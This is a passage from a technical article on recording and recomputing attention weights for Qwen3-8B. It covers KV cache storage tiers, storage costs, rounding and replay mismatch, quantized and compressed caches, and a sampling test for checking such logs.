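Here W_o is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to the head, and the vertical bars denote the vector's length. Suppose the first token, the attention sink, has a weight of 0.60 and a projected value of length 0.1, while a word in the document has a weight of 0.05 and a projected value of length 4. The scaled weights are 0.06 and 0.20, so the word adds over three times as much to the output as the sink.

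This measure uses only the lengths of the projected value vectors, so a program can compute one length per token and query head while the values are still in the cache, and store 295 MB instead of 9.4 GB. It can do this without computing the projected vectors themselves, because |W_o v|² equals v · (W_oᵀ W_o) v, and W_oᵀ W_o is a fixed 128 by 128 matrix for each head (arithmetic).

Complete value vectors can answer a different question, which is how the head's output would change without a given token. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, calculate this in order to decide which cache entries to delete. They remove the token, rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1, and compare the outputs. For a single token, their formula reduces to

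change = a_ij / (1 − a_ij) · (o_i − W_o v_j)

where o_i is the head's projected output. A token whose projected value equals o_i can go without any effect, however large its weight.

The two measures can differ sharply for a sink. If the first token has a weight of 0.60 and a value close to zero, its scaled weight is also close to zero. But removing it redistributes its 0.60 among the other tokens and makes the output vector 2.5 times as long. This fits the finding by Xiao and colleagues that deleting the first few tokens can make a model collapse. The scaled weight is therefore the better guide to where the content came from, while the removal formula is the better guide to what the head depended on.

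Hwang and colleagues also estimate how each removal would change the probabilities of the next token. They add up the changes in all heads and layers and pass the sum through the model's final normalization and output matrix. The estimate leaves out the effect of these changes on later layers. To compute it from a log, a user would also need the final states of all generated tokens, which take 66 MB in the example (arithmetic).

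They compared these ways of ranking tokens. On RULER with texts of 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 79.5 with its full cache. The table shows its scores after each of three methods deleted part of the prompt's cache.

| Ranking based on | Half deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (SnapKV) | 70.8 | 37.1 |
| Error in the attention output (CAOTE) | 73.2 | 46.7 |
| Estimated change in the prediction (Hwang and colleagues) | 73.5 | 56.7 |

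Rankings that include the values did better, especially when little of the cache remained. The methods also differ in other ways, such as how they spread deletions across layers, so the gaps don't measure the benefit of the values alone. Still, the gaps suggest that a log of only the weights is a weaker guide to which cache entries matter than a log from which the values can also be recovered.

### Storing KV caches in host memory and on disk

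Companies that serve models already move KV caches off the GPU so they don't have to run prefill again when a user continues a conversation. *Adaptive Multi-Objective Tiered Storage Configuration for KV Cache in LLM Service* (2026) gives the cache size as several to hundreds of kilobytes per token. Qwen3-8B's 147 KB is well within that range. The software that moves these caches already handles most of the data needed to recompute the weights, so a query log can build on it.

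*A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes three widely used systems, Mooncake, LMCache and SGLang HiCache, that put new entries in host memory first and move them to solid-state drives when that memory fills up. Long requests fill that memory quickly. In one set of coding-agent requests in the paper, the average input was 219,000 tokens, which by my calculation would take 32 GB in Qwen3-8B's format.

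Host memory can hold a service's KV cache only briefly. *Tutti* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 2 TB of it holds about five minutes of the cache, while the 100 TB or more of drives in a commercial server hold over an hour. The same 100 TB would hold about 8,500 logs of queries and keys from the running example, or 43 records of its generated rows (arithmetic). These cache systems also discard old entries when they need space, so logging software should copy the keys to separate storage or mark them so that the cache software does not delete them.

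Reading a cache back from a drive can be slow. Qiu and colleagues tested LMCache with Llama3-8B on 64,000-token texts that were already three-quarters cached. The GPU spent over 70% of the response time waiting for the drives, and recomputing the cache would have been faster with a recent version of vLLM. The delay came from fragmentation rather than the drives themselves. Serving software divides the cache into small blocks scattered over GPU memory, and a 128,000-token cache for a 64-layer model becomes about 260,000 separate pieces.

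Tutti, their own system, lets the GPU send large batches of requests directly to the drives. It reached up to 25.9 GB/s from two drives with a combined peak of 29 GB/s. At 25.9 GB/s, the example's 18.9 GB cache would load in about 0.7 seconds (18.9 / 25.9). Tutti also cut serving cost by 27% compared with LMCache. It stores each layer's keys and values as separate objects, so an analysis should be able to read the keys alone.

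FlatCake, a system built by Huang and colleagues, assigns each session to host memory or a drive at the start and keeps it there. It writes each session's data in one place, layer by layer, so a program can read a whole layer in sequence. This layout suits recomputation, which goes through one layer at a time. In their tests, host memory was 2.4 to 2.5 times as fast to read as the drives. On the coding-agent requests, FlatCake found 91.6% of the tokens in its cache under load, compared with 71.1% for Tutti and two versions of Mooncake.

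Drives write more slowly than they read. The two drives in Qiu and colleagues' tests wrote at up to 12 GB/s, fast enough to save the example's queries and keys in one second. Reading and writing at the same time cut the total speed by 60%, so a service should write its logs when it isn't loading caches. A server with eight GPUs that each log one sequence of the example's length produces about 0.6 GB/s of queries and keys on average, compared with 118 GB/s of attention weights (calculated).

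Compression reduces the size a little further. *LoomKV* (2026) losslessly compresses bfloat16 caches to 0.71 of their original size, which would reduce the example's keys from 9.4 to 6.7 GB. Storing the cache in the 8-bit format FP8 halves its size but changes the model's output. If the model ran on unrounded keys and only the saved copy were in FP8, the recomputed weights would differ from the ones the model used.

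Storing queries and keys costs little. In *Where Should the KV Cache Live?*, Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues (2026) put the price of host memory at roughly a tenth of that of GPU memory per gigabyte, and the price of drives lower still. In their simulation, adding host memory and drives cut the cost per session by a factor of 62, but they explain that the saving came from the storage capacity they assumed rather than from better data placement.

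The table gives a rough cost comparison for one text of the running example, at assumed prices of $0.02 per gigabyte a month for storage and $2 an hour for an A100 (arithmetic).

| Saved data | Storage per month | Each analysis of all generated rows |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | less than $0.0001 | $0.024 |
| Keys and queries | $0.24 | $0.001 |
| Generated rows as weights | $46 | no recomputation |

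At these prices, a month of storage for the keys and queries costs as much as ten full replays. Someone who examines a text once or twice would spend less by keeping the token IDs and running the model again. Saving the queries and keys makes sense when people examine a text often or need results in seconds. It also preserves numbers from the original run, which a replay may not reproduce exactly.

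## How closely recomputed weights match the originals

Attention weights recomputed from saved queries and keys match the originals almost exactly, but weights from a replay can differ more. Rescoring uses the same 16-bit queries and keys as the original run, so only the rounding in the last few operations can differ. A replay also recomputes the queries and keys, so a rounding difference in one layer changes the input to the next. In Qwen3-8B, these differences accumulate over 35 layers before reaching the last one.

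### From an error in the scores to an error in the weights

Suppose every recomputed score in a row is within δ of the original. The numerator of each weight then changes by a factor of at most e^δ, and so does the denominator, because every term in it does. The two errors can point in opposite directions, which gives

e^(−2δ) · a_ij ≤ recomputed weight ≤ e^(2δ) · a_ij

For δ = 0.01, the upper factor is 1.02, so no weight is off by more than about 2%. The error in a small weight can come close to this limit. If the score of "door" in the row for "open" rises by 0.01 and the other three scores fall by 0.01, the weight on "door" rises from 0.0723 to 0.0737, or 1.9%. If the score of "is" rises by 0.01 instead and the other three fall by 0.01, the weight on "is" rises by only 0.9%, because it already has over half of the row's weight.

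| δ | Largest relative change in a weight | Largest absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 172% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 639% | 0.46 |

Both limits also apply to the total weight on a passage. The log-sum-exp changes by at most δ. If the program uses the saved log-sum-exp, the denominator is fixed and each recomputed weight is within a factor of e^δ of the original. Two tokens can swap ranks only if their original weights are within a factor of e^(2δ) of each other.

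Rescoring in 32-bit arithmetic keeps δ very small. The product of two bfloat16 numbers fits exactly into a 32-bit number, so rounding occurs only when the 128 products are added. Even if the absolute values of these products add up to 50 after division by √128, the score is off by at most about 0.0004, and the weight by less than 0.1% (arithmetic). Storing the weight in bfloat16 can cause a larger error.

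Some attention code rounds the scores themselves to bfloat16, which is much less accurate. Bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a score in that range by 0.06 and a weight by up to 13%. The program should keep its scores in 32 bits if the original run used a fused kernel that did the same. If the original run used eager attention with rounded scores, the program has to round them in the same places to get the same weights.

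### Why a replay gives different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adding 1.0 gives 1.0078, while adding the two small numbers to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.0.

GPU software adds numbers in an order that depends on the shape of its input. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four numbers. If the batch has one row, the GPU may split the row between two processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor can take whole rows and compute ((a + b) + c) + d. Other users' requests in the same batch can therefore change the last digits of a result. At long context, attention kernels often split the keys of one row between processors too, and the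 split can depend on the batch. Spreading a model over more GPUs splits the sums further.

A replay changes the shape of the model's inputs, even on the same machine with the same software, because it processes the generated tokens in parallel instead of one at a time.

Different programs also round in different places. A compiled program can combine several operations and keep the intermediate results in 32 bits, while an uncompiled one rounds to 16 bits after each operation. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) found in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* that this difference affects the normalization and rotation of queries and keys in Qwen3, so it changes the attention scores directly.

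### Measured differences

Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens for training. Recomputing them is a replay, but the studies compare next-token probabilities instead of attention weights, so they give only indirect evidence of the error in a log of recomputed weights.

Ke and colleagues compared vLLM with Hugging Face's Transformers, using identical model weights in bfloat16. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the logarithm of a generated token's probability differed by 0.00038 on average, with positive and negative differences partly canceling. This average is an estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A value this small corresponds to typical differences of about 3% in a token's probability (calculated from the KL estimate).

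Single tokens can differ much more. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows a Qwen3-8B example in which the generating program produced "The problem states that", but the training program's most likely token after "states" was a colon with line breaks. In Qwen3-1.7B, the largest difference in log-probability was close to 1.0, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

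More precision does not always bring the two programs closer. When Ke and colleagues kept the intermediate values of the query and key path in 32 bits on the training side, as the compiled vLLM program does, the average mismatch for Qwen3-8B-Base fell by 8.9%. Doing the same for one step of the feed-forward layers alone raised the average from 0.00038 to 0.00042. Using 32 bits in all three places they identified lowered it by 12.5%, so most of the mismatch had other causes. A replay should therefore use the original software, settings and number format, even if a more precise version is available.

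Regenerating an answer from the prompt is much less reliable than replaying its saved tokens. Yuan and colleagues ran models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes, always choosing the most likely token. Across these 12 settings, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16, or about three of the 30 problems. The length of its answers to the same problem varied by about 9,200 tokens. Both figures were zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In one example, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so it chose "have". The two answers differ from that token on, so their attention rows no longer correspond.

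### When capturing changes the run

Recording queries and keys can change what the model computes. Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib, the tool for copying internal states off the GPU, by comparing the output of Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM with and without each kind of hook. Hooks on queries and keys changed the output in bfloat16 but not in 32-bit arithmetic, while hooks on values, hidden states and feed-forward layers left it bit-for-bit identical.

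A hook can change the model's results because it needs a finished tensor in GPU memory. If it sits between two operations that the compiler would have combined, the program has to round the intermediate result to 16 bits. Capturing queries and keys after rotation will probably avoid this, because the combined operation writes them out in 16 bits at that point anyway. The user can check by running the same tokens with and without the hooks and comparing the probabilities.

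A log made with such hooks still accurately records the run it came from. But rerunning the model with hooks to explain an answer it gave without them may record different weights from those in the original run.

### Quantized caches, expert routing and old weights

Some mismatches are far larger than those caused by ordinary rounding. A service may store its KV cache in 8 bits to save memory, so a replay with a 16-bit cache uses different keys. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured this mismatch on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using the same kind of average as Ke and colleagues. With an 8-bit cache, results differed from those of the standard 16-bit engine by 0.52 per token. Keeping only the first layer's cache in 16 bits reduced the difference to 0.0037.

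Most of the first layer's effect came from rounding its keys, which are unusually large in this model. For example, without scaling, the 8-bit format E4M3 rounds a key entry of 99 to 96. If the matching query entry is 2, the score changes by 3 × 2/√128 = 0.53, enough to change a weight by more than half. Qwen3 normalizes its queries and keys, and a similar check on Qwen3-4B gave only 0.005. If a run uses 8-bit keys, the log should hold the 8-bit keys the model used, along with any scale factors, so that the weights can be recomputed.

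In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, causing a large change in the layer's output instead of a slight one. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared vLLM with Transformers at 6,000 positions in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat. On average, the two programs chose different experts in 3.69 of 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. The difference between their scores for possible next tokens had a standard deviation of 0.336, compared with 0.079 in a model without experts.

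Different expert choices at the current token explain only part of this. Where the choices matched in all 24 layers, the standard deviation was still 0.240, possibly because earlier tokens had gone to different experts, which produced different keys and values. Saving the choices for every token lets a replay repeat them. With four experts chosen in each of 24 layers and one byte per choice, this takes 12 MB for 128,000 tokens (arithmetic). The running example, Qwen3-8B, has no experts and so doesn't have this problem.

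A replay with slightly outdated model weights is harder to notice. In tests by Yu, Wang and colleagues, generating with model weights up to eight training updates old gave a mismatch of 0.0028, compared with 0.0008 for the standard engine with current weights. Someone could easily mistake a difference of that size for rounding. Recording a checksum of the weight files, the configuration and the software versions takes almost no space and makes it possible to check whether a replay used the same model and setup.

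### What deterministic inference costs

To match the original to the last bit, a replay must add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. Batch-invariant kernels do this by fixing how they divide each sum. VeXact, the reference engine in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, uses such kernels, shares a single model implementation between training and inference, and does not split a row's keys between processors. Its token probabilities exactly match those of the training program.

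Batch-invariant kernels are slower because their fixed order prevents the GPU from using its fastest methods. In a test by Zhao and colleagues with a batch of 32 requests, these kernels lengthened a decoding step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Across their tests, throughput fell by up to 74%.

Their own system, CORUN, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes the shape of the batch instead. It processes each prompt alone and pads every decoding batch to the same size with dummy tokens. The step then takes 32.6 milliseconds. This suits a busy server, but with a single active request and more than 64 slots, CORUN was slower than the batch-invariant kernels. The guarantee also fails if the hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs sharing the model changes.

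A replay benefits from a fixed batch shape only if it feeds in the saved tokens one at a time, as in the original run. At the calculated limit of 57 tokens a second, replaying the 8,000 generated tokens this way would take 140 seconds, compared with a calculated 4.5 seconds in parallel from a saved cache. Batch-invariant kernels can make a parallel replay exact, but only if the original run used them too. For an attention log, saving queries and keys is usually better because it slows each step less.

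### Caches with missing keys

Some services delete part of the KV cache during generation to save memory. The final cache then lacks keys that earlier tokens attended to, and a replay with a complete cache includes keys that later tokens could not use. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, describe several ways to choose what to delete:

- H2O adds up the attention each token has received and deletes the token with the lowest total after each step.
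- SnapKV chooses once, at the end of the prompt, based on the attention from the most recent tokens.
- TriAttention judges keys by the geometry of the model's queries and keys and clears space about every 128 tokens.

Deleting cache entries during generation changes the model's behaviour enough that a replay with a complete cache doesn't reproduce the original run's attention weights. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B scored 40.8% with its full cache. With the cache limited to 2,048 tokens, it scored 32.9% using TriAttention and 20.0% using SnapKV.

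The effect on one row is easy to calculate if the queries and keys are otherwise the same. Let m be the total weight that the kept tokens would have with a complete cache. Then

weight of a kept token in the deployed run = a_ij / m

log-sum-exp in the deployed run = LSE_i + ln m

where a_ij and LSE_i come from the complete cache. If m = 0.6, a token that had a weight of 0.05 in the deployed run shows up in the replay with only 0.03, and 40% of the row's weight goes to tokens that the model could no longer read. From the second layer on, the queries and keys differ as well, because the first layer's output has changed.

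The saved log-sum-exp reveals this error. In the example, it is 0.51 lower than the value recomputed from all the keys, so weights computed with it add up to 1.67 instead of 1.

Other methods keep every key but let each query read only some of them. Behnam, Sobhani and colleagues (2026) examined RocketKV in *RoCoKV*. RocketKV also deletes some keys after the prompt, then uses approximate scores to select from the rest at each step. When it selected 128 tokens per step, only about 19% of them were in the exact top 128, and its selection held about 60% as much attention weight as the exact one. Switching to the exact selection changed the most likely next token at 1.4% of the steps where the model was most certain and 65% of those where it was least certain. A program therefore can't identify the keys the model read by recomputing the scores afterwards and picking the largest.

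To recompute the weights of such runs, the log needs the following data in addition to the queries (sizes are arithmetic for the running example):

- A copy of every key, made before the cache deletes it. This takes 9.4 GB, as with a complete cache.
- The step at which each key-value head lost each key. At 4 bytes per entry, this takes at most 147 MB.
- The keys selected for each query, if the selection changes from step to step. A list of 128 positions for each key-value head takes 1.2 GB for the generated tokens.
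- The original position of each entry, if the software moves entries around. One version of TriAttention fills gaps with the newest tokens, which scrambles their order in memory.
- The log-sum-exp of each row from the original run.

The program can then mask every key that the model could not attend to at that step. A replay should apply the saved deletions instead of running the deletion method again, since a small rounding difference could change which tokens the method deletes.

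### Testing a log with one step in 1,000

The complete rows from eight steps that help to check a list of heads can also test recomputed weights. In the running example, this means one step in 1,000, with 9,216 rows that take about 2.3 GB:

1. Choose one random step from each block of 1,000. Save the complete rows of all heads in bfloat16 and each row's log-sum-exp in 32 bits, taken from the fused kernel if possible.
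2. Recompute the same rows by the method under test, without using the saved weights.
3. Compare the log-sum-exps and the 64 largest weights of each row.
4. Compare the rank order, ignoring swaps between tokens whose weights are nearly equal.
5. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of weights in each row and halve the sum. This gives the share of the row's attention that has moved.
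6. List the results by layer, head and step, with the worst rows as well as the averages.

Taking the log-sum-exp from the kernel matters because the kernel's value does not depend on the scoring routine. A fault in that routine, such as a missing mask, could affect both the saved and the recomputed rows, so comparing them might not reveal it.

When weights are recomputed from saved queries and keys, the log-sum-exps should match the originals to about 0.001 and the weights should match to within 1%. Most of the difference in the weights comes from storing them in bfloat16. Replays have no comparable standard, but a user can set one by replaying the text twice with different batch sizes and measuring the difference between the results. If the original rows differ from both replays by much more than that, rounding is probably not the only cause. The pattern of errors helps identify other causes.

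| Pattern in the sampled rows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Small errors that tend to grow from layer to layer | Different kernels, batch or number of GPUs |
| Clear errors in the first layer already | Quantized cache, different weights or different YaRN settings |
| A sudden jump at one layer for some tokens | Different choice of experts |
| Recomputed log-sum-exp too high | Keys that the original run had deleted or skipped |
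| Rows that match those of the neighbouring step | Rows saved under the wrong token |

The first layer is a useful check because its queries and keys depend only on each token's ID and position, so rounding differences can barely accumulate.

Yu, Wang and colleagues used a similarly small test to predict which settings would harm training. They generated two answers to each of 16 problems and had the standard engine rescore the same tokens. This took 24 minutes on one GPU for six settings. They then tested five predictions in full training runs, and all five were correct. None of these cases was close to the limit, so the researchers have not yet shown that the test can separate borderline ones.

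A sample of eight steps has only about an 8% chance of including a fault that occurs at one step in 100. The log-sum-exps saved for all generated rows can be used to check the steps in between. Replays can also be checked against the probabilities of the generated tokens, which take up only 32 KB for the whole answer. The user needs to know which probabilities the software reports, because they can differ from those the program used to draw the token, as *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

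The same rows can test a top-k record. The program sorts each complete row and checks whether the saved list holds its k largest weights, ignoring near ties at the end of the list. It should report the share of correct positions separately from the share of the row's weight on the list, since these can differ as widely as they did for RocketKV. It can also add up the true weight on a passage of interest and compare that total with the passage's weight on the list. If a passage receives 0.20 in the complete row but only 0.02 on the list, k is too small for that head, even if the list holds most of the row's total weight.

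The program adds up the attention that all 1,152 heads give the passage and calculates what share comes from a given list of heads. If the total is 8.0 and the 40 listed heads account for 6.0, the list covers 75% of it. The attention sink needs to be outside the passage, or it will dominate the total. Retrieval heads are active only in short bursts, so eight random steps may include none at which the model copies from the document. Adding one or two steps from the middle of a quotation, at about 0.29 GB each, ensures that the test includes steps when these heads are active.
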